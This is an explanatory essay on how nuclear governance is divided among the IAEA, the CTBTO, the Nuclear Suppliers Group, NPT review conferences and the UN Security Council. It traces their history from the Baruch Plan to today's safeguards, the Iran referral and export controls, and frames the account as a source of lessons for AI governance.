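# How nuclear governance was divided among separate bodies, and what that implies for dividing AI governance

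## Which bodies govern nuclear technology, and what does each do?

Nuclear governance is the collection of treaties, organisations and informal agreements through which states share the civil uses of nuclear energy and try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Several bodies divide the work, with no single world authority in charge. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna inspects nuclear material, and the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, also in Vienna, monitors the globe for nuclear tests. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting governments, agrees rules for trade. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review how they are carrying it out. The United Nations Security Council can penalise a state that breaks its commitments, unless a permanent member vetoes the penalty. Several proposals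 for governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally copy all or part of this arrangement.

### The material and the bargain

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and most nuclear controls consist of monitoring those two materials and the machines that produce them. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. Engineers enrich uranium by turning it into a gas and passing it through a long series of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. At each stage, the gas near the axis comes out slightly richer in uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bomb-makers want about 90%.

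The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and the early stages take the most work. By the standard formula for separation work, enriching uranium to 4% takes roughly two thirds of the work needed to reach bomb grade. A civil programme can therefore turn to military use quickly. Inspectors calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before June 2025, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A 2015 agreement, now defunct, had set the limit at 3.67%.

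Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant can then extract it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Here too, the civil and military processes are much the same. Competent physicists have long been able to work out a crude bomb design, but making the material takes large plants, specialised equipment and usually years, so governments chose to count the material.

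The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, sets the terms on which most countries have access to nuclear technology. Its eleven short articles appear in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty divides states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

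Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits the five nuclear-weapon states not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Article II commits the other parties not to acquire them. Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts this material to weapons. Article III also bars all parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply. In return, Article IV preserves an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits parties that have the technology to share it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good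 faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

The treaty's safeguards obligation is firmer than its disarmament obligation. A founding party without nuclear weapons had 180 days to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement and eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring it into force. Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline beyond "an early date" and provides for no inspections.

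The NPT also has no secretariat or inspectorate of its own. Its drafters gave the job of inspection to the IAEA, which already existed. The American, British and Soviet governments became depositaries, which hold the ratifications and convene conferences on request. A party that wishes to leave must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council. The drafters gave nobody the job of deciding which equipment counts as "especially designed or prepared". Fifteen supplier states took it up themselves, in informal meetings that began in Vienna in 1971 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Amending the treaty also depends on the IAEA, because a change needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states and of every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time.

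### The bodies

The IAEA is by far the largest of the nuclear organisations and predates the NPT by eleven years. Its founders told it to promote civil nuclear energy and to carry out inspections, and it still does both. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million of the €436.1 million operating budget for 2026, or 39%, to verification; the rest funds administration and work on power, medicine, farming and safety. ABC17 News' *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, a CNN fact sheet, puts the IAEA's staff at about 2,500. Mehr News Agency (2026) reported from the Agency's General Conference that Director General Rafael Grossi welcomed Timor-Leste as the 182nd member in September 2026.

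By mid-2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, and 144 of them had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The NPT also has 191 parties, but the two groups differ. India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the treaty but let the Agency inspect particular facilities, and a few small NPT parties have not yet brought a safeguards agreement into force.

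The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) exists only as a Preparatory Commission, because its treaty is not yet in force. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) outlaws all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, according to New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary*. The commission's mandate is to prepare for the treaty to take effect. By the end of 2025, it had certified 293 of the 321 stations planned for its International Monitoring System, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). This worldwide network detects the shock waves, underwater sound, low-frequency airborne sound and radioactive traces of an explosion. The CTBTO employed 340 people from 92 countries in July 2025, as it told a conference on bringing the treaty into force (CTBTO, 2025). Its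 budget for 2026 is US$139.31 million, according to the CTBTO's *The Organization*, while the IAEA's regular budget for the same year is €442.1 million.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is not based on a treaty. It was founded in 1975, "following a nuclear explosion" (India's, the year before), and has 48 participating governments, according to its slides for diplomats in New York (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The Zangger Committee also still meets, with 39 members. The NSG's members agree on a trigger list of nuclear items that should be sold only under safeguards, and a dual-use list of goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. Each government then applies the group's guidelines through its own export licences. The NSG has so little administrative apparatus that the IAEA publishes the group's paper explaining its work to outsiders.

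The only organ that the NPT's own text provides for is the review conference, which is just a meeting. A final document needs unanimous approval, and the parties last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*). The conferences of 2015, 2022 and May 2026 all ended without one. Jiji attributed the latest failure to differences over disarmament, whereas Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blamed a deadlock over Iran. The treaty stays in force despite these failures, but experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) think they weaken its legitimacy. The parties, which number 191 according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026), are due to try again in 2031.

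The Security Council takes up cases that other bodies refer to it. It is the only body here that can order sanctions binding on every UN member, and its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Council for not complying with its safeguards obligations, the first referral of Iran in twenty years. Russia and China voted against, and AFP called the move largely symbolic because either can veto sanctions.

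| | IAEA | CTBTO Preparatory Commission | NSG | NPT review conference | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1957 | 1996 | 1975 | First met in 1975 | 1945 |
| Legal basis | IAEA Statute (a treaty) | Resolution of the states that signed the CTBT | None; agreed guidelines | NPT, Article VIII | UN Charter |
| Members | 182 states | 187 signatories, of which 178 have ratified | 48 governments | 191 parties | 15 states, five of them permanent |
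| Staff | About 2,500 | 340 | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own; UN staff serve it |
| Budget for 2026 | €442.1m regular, including capital; €758.9m with other funds, about a quarter of which it has still to raise | US$139.31m | None | No standing budget | Part of the UN's |
| How it decides | Board of 35 states, by vote | Plenary of all signatories sets policy | Consensus | Unanimity for a final document | Nine votes of 15 and no veto |
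| What it cannot do | Enter a site against the state's will, or punish anyone | Order an on-site inspection while the CTBT is not in force | Stop a sale that a government has decided to allow | Investigate a party or enforce the treaty | Act against the wishes of a permanent member |
| Sources of figures | IAEA, ABC17 News, Mehr News Agency | CTBTO, New Era | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Việt Nam News, Jiji Press | UN Charter |

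Governments also negotiate new arms agreements in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body of 65 states in Geneva that acts only by consensus. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, cannot bind its members, but it can adopt a text that the Conference has failed to agree on. It did this with the test ban in September 1996, after India refused its consent in Geneva. The vote was 158 to 3, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026).

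### Division by task, by membership and by region

Functional division means giving each task of governance (inspection, monitoring, trade control, review) to a separate body. Scholars of international relations use a wider term, regime complex, for a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. The nuclear bodies fit this definition fairly well. The NSG does not answer to the IAEA, and the CTBTO does not answer to the NPT's review conferences. The Security Council fits a little less well because its binding decisions override a state's other treaty obligations, but it does not direct the other bodies' daily work.

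A gap between bodies is either a task that no body holds or a failed handover from one body to another. The Iranian referral could become a failed handover. The Board has done its part, but Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that he expected the effort to stall at the Council.

Nuclear governance is also divided by membership, since some rules bind only some states. India, Israel and Pakistan joined the IAEA in 1957, but none has ever joined the NPT or takes part in the NSG. India has sat for decades on the IAEA Board, which oversees NPT inspections. Merging all the nuclear bodies would end the division by task but leave these three countries outside the treaty.

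Regional bodies do some of the same work as a global body, but over a smaller area. Article III of the NPT allows for this by letting states conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six western European states founded by a 1957 treaty, has its own inspectors, who check civil nuclear material throughout the European Union alongside the IAEA's. Their checks include civil material in France, which as a nuclear-weapon state has no duty under the NPT to accept inspection. In 1991, before either had joined the NPT, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. They then brought in the IAEA by a four-party agreement. In both regions a plant may receive two sets of inspectors, which duplicates work and causes some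 friction over who relies on whose measurements.

### One purchase, followed through the bodies

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state, a party to the NPT with a safeguards agreement in force, orders gas centrifuge rotor tubes from a foreign manufacturer.

When a company wants to export centrifuge tubes, its own government's licensing office is the first body to see the sale, and perhaps the only one. If that government belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the tubes are on the group's trigger list, and officials should refuse a licence unless the buyer accepts safeguards on the plant. The NSG itself does not see the contract or keep a register of sales, although its members tell one another about licences they have refused. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may also learn of the export, because states with an additional protocol report such shipments to it. A buyer can try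 to avoid these controls by finding a supplier outside the NSG's 48 members, or by ordering high-strength metal and electric drives instead of finished tubes and hoping that nobody connects the orders.

Once the state starts to build the plant, the IAEA is responsible for inspecting it. The owner must hand over the design, and inspectors can check the building against it. This works for plants the state has declared. To find an undeclared centrifuge plant, the IAEA has to piece together satellite images, trade reports, traces of uranium in dust samples and any intelligence governments choose to share, and then persuade the state to let inspectors in.

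The IAEA can monitor uranium best once it enters the enrichment machines. Inspectors weigh the cylinders of gas, take samples to measure enrichment, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits, so they have a good chance of noticing uranium enriched to 60% where the owner declared 4%. This monitoring depends on access. According to Mehr News Agency, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its General Conference in September 2026 that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran after the attacks of late February and had since carried out only one inspection, at the Bushehr power station in June. For more than a year, it had been unable to track the enriched uranium at the sites bombed in 2025.

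The next step is making the bomb itself, which involves casting and machining the metal, shaping the conventional explosives, and testing the detonators. Much of this work can be done with no nuclear material present, so the IAEA can't detect it by accounting for that material. Governments disagree about how far the Agency's mandate covers such work.

If the state then tested its device underground, the CTBTO's seismic stations would detect the shock within minutes. Days later, its radionuclide stations might detect radioactive xenon that had seeped out, which would distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. The CTBTO would pass the data to its 187 signatories, which would have to judge for themselves who had done what. Any sanctions would depend on the five permanent members of the Security Council.

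## How did inspection of nuclear material come to sit in the IAEA?

Under the first plan that the United States put to the United Nations, one international authority would have mined uranium, run the dangerous plants and leased out the fuel. No country would have owned an enrichment plant, so most of today's inspections would have been unnecessary. The plan had failed by the end of 1946. The IAEA grew out of a much more modest American proposal in 1953 for a bank of nuclear material, and governments gradually turned the agency into an inspectorate.

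### The authority that governments did not create

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted its findings, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They first studied an inspection system, because earlier American plans had included one, and concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspection alone offered "no prospect of security".

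The consultants had several reasons. Because civil and military work overlap, rival states that ran their own plants would suspect one another, and each would have a motive to cheat first. Inspectors could not look for a process they had never heard of, and a cheating operator would hide the discoveries that mattered. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want a job that was mostly auditing and looking for bad faith. They cited an estimate that a single plant using gaseous diffusion, the main enrichment method of the time, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments.

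The consultants' remedy was an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the refineries, large reactors and separation plants, and do its own research, even on explosives, so that nobody could get ahead of it. States could run small research reactors, and later power reactors, under licence, using material that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. They thought this would make cheating much easier to detect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. But if states may enrich uranium for reactors, an enrichment plant can be lawful or unlawful depending on what its operators do inside.

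Part of this scheme relied on denaturing, which does not work the way people then believed, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations written for AI policy. The licensed reactors would therefore have needed more inspection than the consultants expected.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority, which would own or manage everything dangerous, but left more of the mining and refining to private firms. Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that there would be little time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.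 The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan also put a survey of Soviet resources first, so the United States could have learned a great deal and still withdrawn without losing much.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some other delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic."

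The United States and the Soviet Union moved closer on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter from the Soviet archives in which a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council. But in December the Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the other ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could go no further.

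Better terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American administration had also lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Both governments had accepted inspection in principle, and it was later adopted without the international ownership that Oppenheimer's group thought it needed.

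### From fuel bank to inspectorate

By December 1953 the United States had carried out 42 test explosions and the Soviet Union had its own bombs. In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would store the material and allot it to medicine, farming and electricity generation, especially in countries short of power. Eisenhower presented the lack of inspection as an advantage, saying governments could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection and control.

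The IAEA Statute opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. Article II tells the Agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. This control covered only help that passed through the Agency or came under its supervision. Within those projects, however, the Agency could approve reactor designs, require states to deposit surplus plutonium with it, and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" that the safeguards required. India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected that such controls would burden countries that needed help but not those that already had bombs.

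Another clause, Article III.A.5, turned out to matter more. It lets the Agency apply safeguards, "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement", so states could ask the Agency to inspect under an agreement it had played no part in making.

The fuel bank was little used because the United States preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly, under its own agreements and with its own inspectors. The Agency's first sizeable supply deal was only three tonnes of natural uranium, for Japan in 1959, but it led the Board to write inspection rules, which it adopted in 1961. In 1963 the United States began handing its inspections over to the Agency, starting with those in Japan. The Soviet government, which had resisted Agency safeguards, began to support them at about the same time. By the mid-1960s the IAEA had inspection rules, some inspectors, and both superpowers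 on its Board.

The negotiators of the NPT therefore had an inspectorate available. Creating a new one would probably have meant another long negotiation over seats, money and staff. The negotiators mainly disagreed over whether the IAEA would inspect western Europe, which Euratom already inspected. The Soviet government would not accept a system in which West Germany's allies vouched for it, and the Euratom states did not want a second set of inspectors. In August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations tabled identical drafts with Article III, on safeguards, left blank. The text they agreed on in January 1968 let states conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA jointly, so Euratom could keep inspecting as its partner.

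A committee of the IAEA Board then spent 1970 and 1971 writing the model for these contracts, known as comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful programme. West Germany and Japan worried about industrial espionage and about costs that their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would avoid, so they pressed for light inspections and largely got them. On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in declared plants, which is much less access than the Statute gave them in the Agency's own projects. To ease the complaint about unequal treatment, the United States and Britain offered to open civil plants to inspection, and all five nuclear-weapon states now have such voluntary offer agreements. States with very little nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures.

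### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. A state divides its plants into material balance areas, zones in which operators can measure everything that enters and leaves, and sends the IAEA the design of each plant and an opening inventory. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, lists what an operator must later report in each physical inventory listing: the type of material, its quantity, its form, its exact location and any changes since the last report. The Agency uses these figures to calculate a balance for the period:

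material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + receipts) − (shipments + closing inventory)

A result above zero does not prove theft, because scales and samples have errors and material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors judge how large a discrepancy matters by comparing it with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium, and at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, with some allowance for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and some physicists argue that a skilled designer needs less, so the plutonium figure is not especially cautious. The roughly 440 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium that Iran held in June 2025 contained over ten significant quantities.

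The balance is easy to draw up at an ordinary power reactor, because the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid and moves the plutonium through tanks and pipes as a liquid.

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the operator of a plant that size can measure the flow to within 1%, which the IAEA has long treated as a realistic standard for reprocessing, the error in the annual balance is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

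The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an inspector who accepts a 5% risk of false alarm must set the alarm at 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. A theft would have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm only if it reached about 3.3 standard deviations, or 263 kilograms, which is enough for 33 bombs. A theft of 8 kilograms would trigger it about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was taken.

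Monthly balances lower the reliably detectable loss to about 22 kilograms, because the same plant handles 667 kilograms in a month and a 1% error is less than 7 kilograms. But the operator has to measure what is inside the equipment each time, and a faulty calibration produces the same error every month, which a patient thief could exploit. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that its smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over a quarter of a century. After months of recalculation, it still could not account for 59 kilograms. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen, but the accounts could not rule out theft.

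The IAEA supplements accounts of nuclear material with its own checks. It seals containers and uses cameras to record whether anyone moves them, so inspectors don't have to measure the same material twice. Inspectors also visit, sometimes at short notice, to check the operator's books and to count and weigh a random sample of items. They are present at the largest reprocessing plants whenever those plants run. The Agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

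Analysts in Vienna then compare the state's own reports with the inspectors' findings and with other sources, such as satellite pictures and trade data from other governments. Krawec describes one of their tools, an internal database that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to sort by country. She argues that the system works because of this cross-checking, since a false declaration has to agree with sources that the state doesn't control. About once a year the Agency draws a conclusion about each state.

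### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order as late as November 1990. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers. Working with a special UN commission, the agency discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium in electromagnetic separators, a method that the Americans had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as wasteful. They also had centrifuge and weapon design projects. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors visited.

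The inspectors missed the secret uranium because it had never been in the accounts they checked. The agreement legally covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, declared or not, but the IAEA checked only what Iraq had declared, as governments had wanted. The Agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a hidden plant, and it had little information on which to base a request.

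Iraq's programme supports part of the argument that Oppenheimer's group made in 1946. Because states may own enrichment plants, inspectors had no simple sign that Iraq's enrichment work was illegal, and they were not looking for an obsolete method. But the group had also claimed that the path from mine to bomb would be too large to conceal once all national work was banned. Iraq's programme employed thousands of people and still escaped notice, at least until the war. The comparison is imperfect, because an Atomic Development Authority would have had wider access to the country, but it suggests that the group was too confident.

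In 1992 the IAEA Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to special inspections, and North Korea refused one the following year. The larger change came in May 1997, when the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state then has to report on uranium mines, research into the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, every building at a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for uranium or plutonium particles, which are very hard to remove completely.

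The Additional Protocol also changes what the Agency can conclude. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Agency reports that declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, the Agency can report, after a longer investigation, that all of the state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, meaning that it has found no sign of anything undeclared.

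Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can search a place only if they have a reason connected with the state's declarations or with an inconsistency, and the state can shield commercially sensitive equipment from view. The protocol is voluntary, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not accepted it by mid-2025. Iran agreed to apply it in 2016 but stopped in February 2021.

### Referral

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy the breach, and must report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the new Board's 35 members for their nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the rest. A referral needs only a simple majority of those voting, not the two thirds required for the budget,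 so no single government can block a case at this stage.

Referral is not as automatic as the wording suggests, because the Board decides whether a breach amounts to non-compliance, a term the Statute does not define. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the Board expressed serious concern without referring the case. Referring Iran took more than three years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) traces the case to 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed the hidden programme. Inspections followed, but the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and it referred the case in February 2006. Some of this delay was useful, because European governments were using the threat of referral to negotiate a suspension of enrichment.

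The Security Council's response to a referral depends on its permanent members. In 2006 all five were willing to act on Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6 to refer Syria for building a secret reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes from the Iranian case that enforcement often depends on the preferences of individual states, especially the great powers. The Board's renewed referral of Iran in September 2026 faces the same obstacle as its referral of Syria.

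Baruch had predicted this. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on historians of the period, think his stand on the veto had little strategic value, because the only real sanction against a state determined to build a bomb would have been the threat of war, which the great powers could make without a vote. That seems right for a conflict between Washington and Moscow in 1946. It is less convincing for smaller states, because trade sanctions can hurt them, and a Russian or Chinese veto can block those sanctions, the main penalty short of force.

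### Promotion and control in one organisation

Critics have long complained that an organisation that spreads nuclear technology should not also inspect it. Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly for a similar reason, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics of the IAEA fear that its officials will go easy on governments whose programmes they are helping to build, and that this help will teach skills useful for weapons.

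There is little evidence in these cases that inspectors were lenient in order to promote nuclear power. They missed the Iraqi programme because governments had restricted where they could go, and a separate inspectorate with the same agreements would have missed it too. There is a stronger case that combining promotion with inspection makes inspection harder to fund. Developing countries on the Board want spending on technical help to grow in step with spending on safeguards, so each increase for inspectors has to be negotiated. From the mid-1980s until 2003, members allowed the regular budget no real growth, even as the amount of material under safeguards rose, though that freeze had more to do with the large contributors' thrift than with promotion.

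Defenders of the arrangement reply that promoting nuclear technology brought states into the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues draw this lesson from both the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, which offer help with peaceful uses as a reason to join. The history supports them on the founding. Governments had rejected a powerful international control agency in 1946, and many joined the IAEA in 1957 for reactors and isotopes. When the NPT required inspections a decade later, they already belonged to the organisation that had inspectors. Even India, Israel and Pakistan, which rejected the NPT, remain members of the IAEA.

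The reply explains less about why states accept inspection today. Most accept it because the NPT obliges them to, or because suppliers will not sell them a reactor otherwise, and the Agency's own aid is small by comparison.

Oppenheimer's group gave a different reason for combining the tasks. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described engineers who would visit a licensed reactor to advise its operators and would notice misuse while they were there. The group thought this would work better than any direct attempt to inspect. The IAEA gets only part of this benefit, because a separate department handles safeguards and keeps its findings confidential.

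The Agency's promotional work does give the Board something to withhold. Under Article XII.C, the Board can cut off assistance to a state that fails to correct a breach and ask for the return of equipment and material. In 2007, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions, the Board halted or restricted 22 of the Agency's 55 technical projects involving Iran, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

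## Why do exporting states control nuclear trade through a club of their own?

Iran could manage without the IAEA's technical projects because its first centrifuge designs had come from a Pakistani smuggling network. The IAEA has no power over nuclear trade, whether smuggled or lawful. Instead, since 1975 the main exporting governments have agreed among themselves which exports to refuse and what terms to set for the rest.

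### Why the IAEA did not get the job

The NPT's export rule binds each party separately, and the treaty does not list the equipment it covers. Somebody had to write a list and revise it as enrichment methods changed. If the list had been part of the treaty, adding a new type of valve or pump would have required a formal amendment.

The IAEA's Board could have kept the list, since it already wrote the inspection rules. But the Board decides by vote and its members include customers such as India, so suppliers would have risked letting buyers decide what they could buy. That motive is an inference from the Board's membership. The suppliers' stated motive was competition with one another. The Zangger Committee's history, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), describes a search for export terms "on a basis of fair commercial competition". A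 supplier that insisted on safeguards when others did not would lose orders to them, and the suppliers could remove the temptation to drop safeguards by agreeing among themselves.

By 1974 the Committee had settled on two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. Together they became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards. A member that sells to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT must obtain a promise that no material from the sale will go into explosives, make sure that the IAEA will inspect, and require the buyer to apply the same terms if it resells the goods. Each member told the others in writing, rather than by treaty, that it would apply the terms through its own export law. Most also wrote to the IAEA's Director General, who sent the letters to every IAEA member state. The Agency has published suppliers' rules ever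 since, though it had no part in writing them.

The Committee amends its list by consensus, and sometimes does so late. Inspectors found Iraq's electromagnetic separators in 1991, but the Committee did not add equipment for that method until April 1994.

### India's test and the London meetings

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British archives, explains that CIRUS was not under safeguards partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. The test did not breach the NPT because India had not joined it.

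The Zangger Committee was badly placed to respond because France would not accept export rules linked to the NPT. France had stayed out of the treaty, which it thought discriminatory, and French firms were selling reactors and reprocessing plants abroad. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that it might have been wiser to write the Committee's terms without tying them to the treaty.

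Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, discussed a new group with his planning staff that July. The State Department invited only Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, because it thought a small group was more likely to agree. The French warned that they would not accept new institutions to formalise the result. They wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted technology sales to the communist bloc. The suppliers needed a second club because France was outside the NPT, and that club has no staff partly because France disliked institutions.

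The seven governments met in London from 1975 and soon agreed on most of the terms of sale and on a trigger list that drew on the Zangger Committee's. A buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods for explosions and to guard them properly. An enrichment plant supplied by a member could not enrich uranium above 20% without that member's consent.

The suppliers could not agree to sell only to countries with full-scope safeguards, their name for the comprehensive safeguards that the NPT already required of its parties without nuclear weapons. Without this condition, a buyer can run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected plant of its own. In September 1975 the British believed that four of the seven governments supported the condition and that two more would accept it if France did, which left France alone holding it up. British officials also suggested a compromise under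 which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, but the Americans did not expect it to work.

Choosing further members was just as political. The group left out Australia because inviting one uranium seller would have meant also inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon. In November 1975 the members discussed bringing in customers, possibly including India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. Press leaks about the secret talks made them worry about looking like a cartel, and in February 1978 the IAEA published their guidelines on behalf of fifteen governments. The group then did not meet for thirteen years. Stewart attributes the gap to the deadlock with France and to President Carter, who cared mainly about stopping reprocessing.

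### How the group works

The suppliers began meeting again because of Iraq, whose engineers had bought ordinary industrial goods that no list covered and used them to make equipment that the lists did cover. In Warsaw in April 1992, the members adopted guidelines for dual-use goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new trigger-list exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. France, which had earlier objected to that condition, no longer did, and it joined the NPT the same year.

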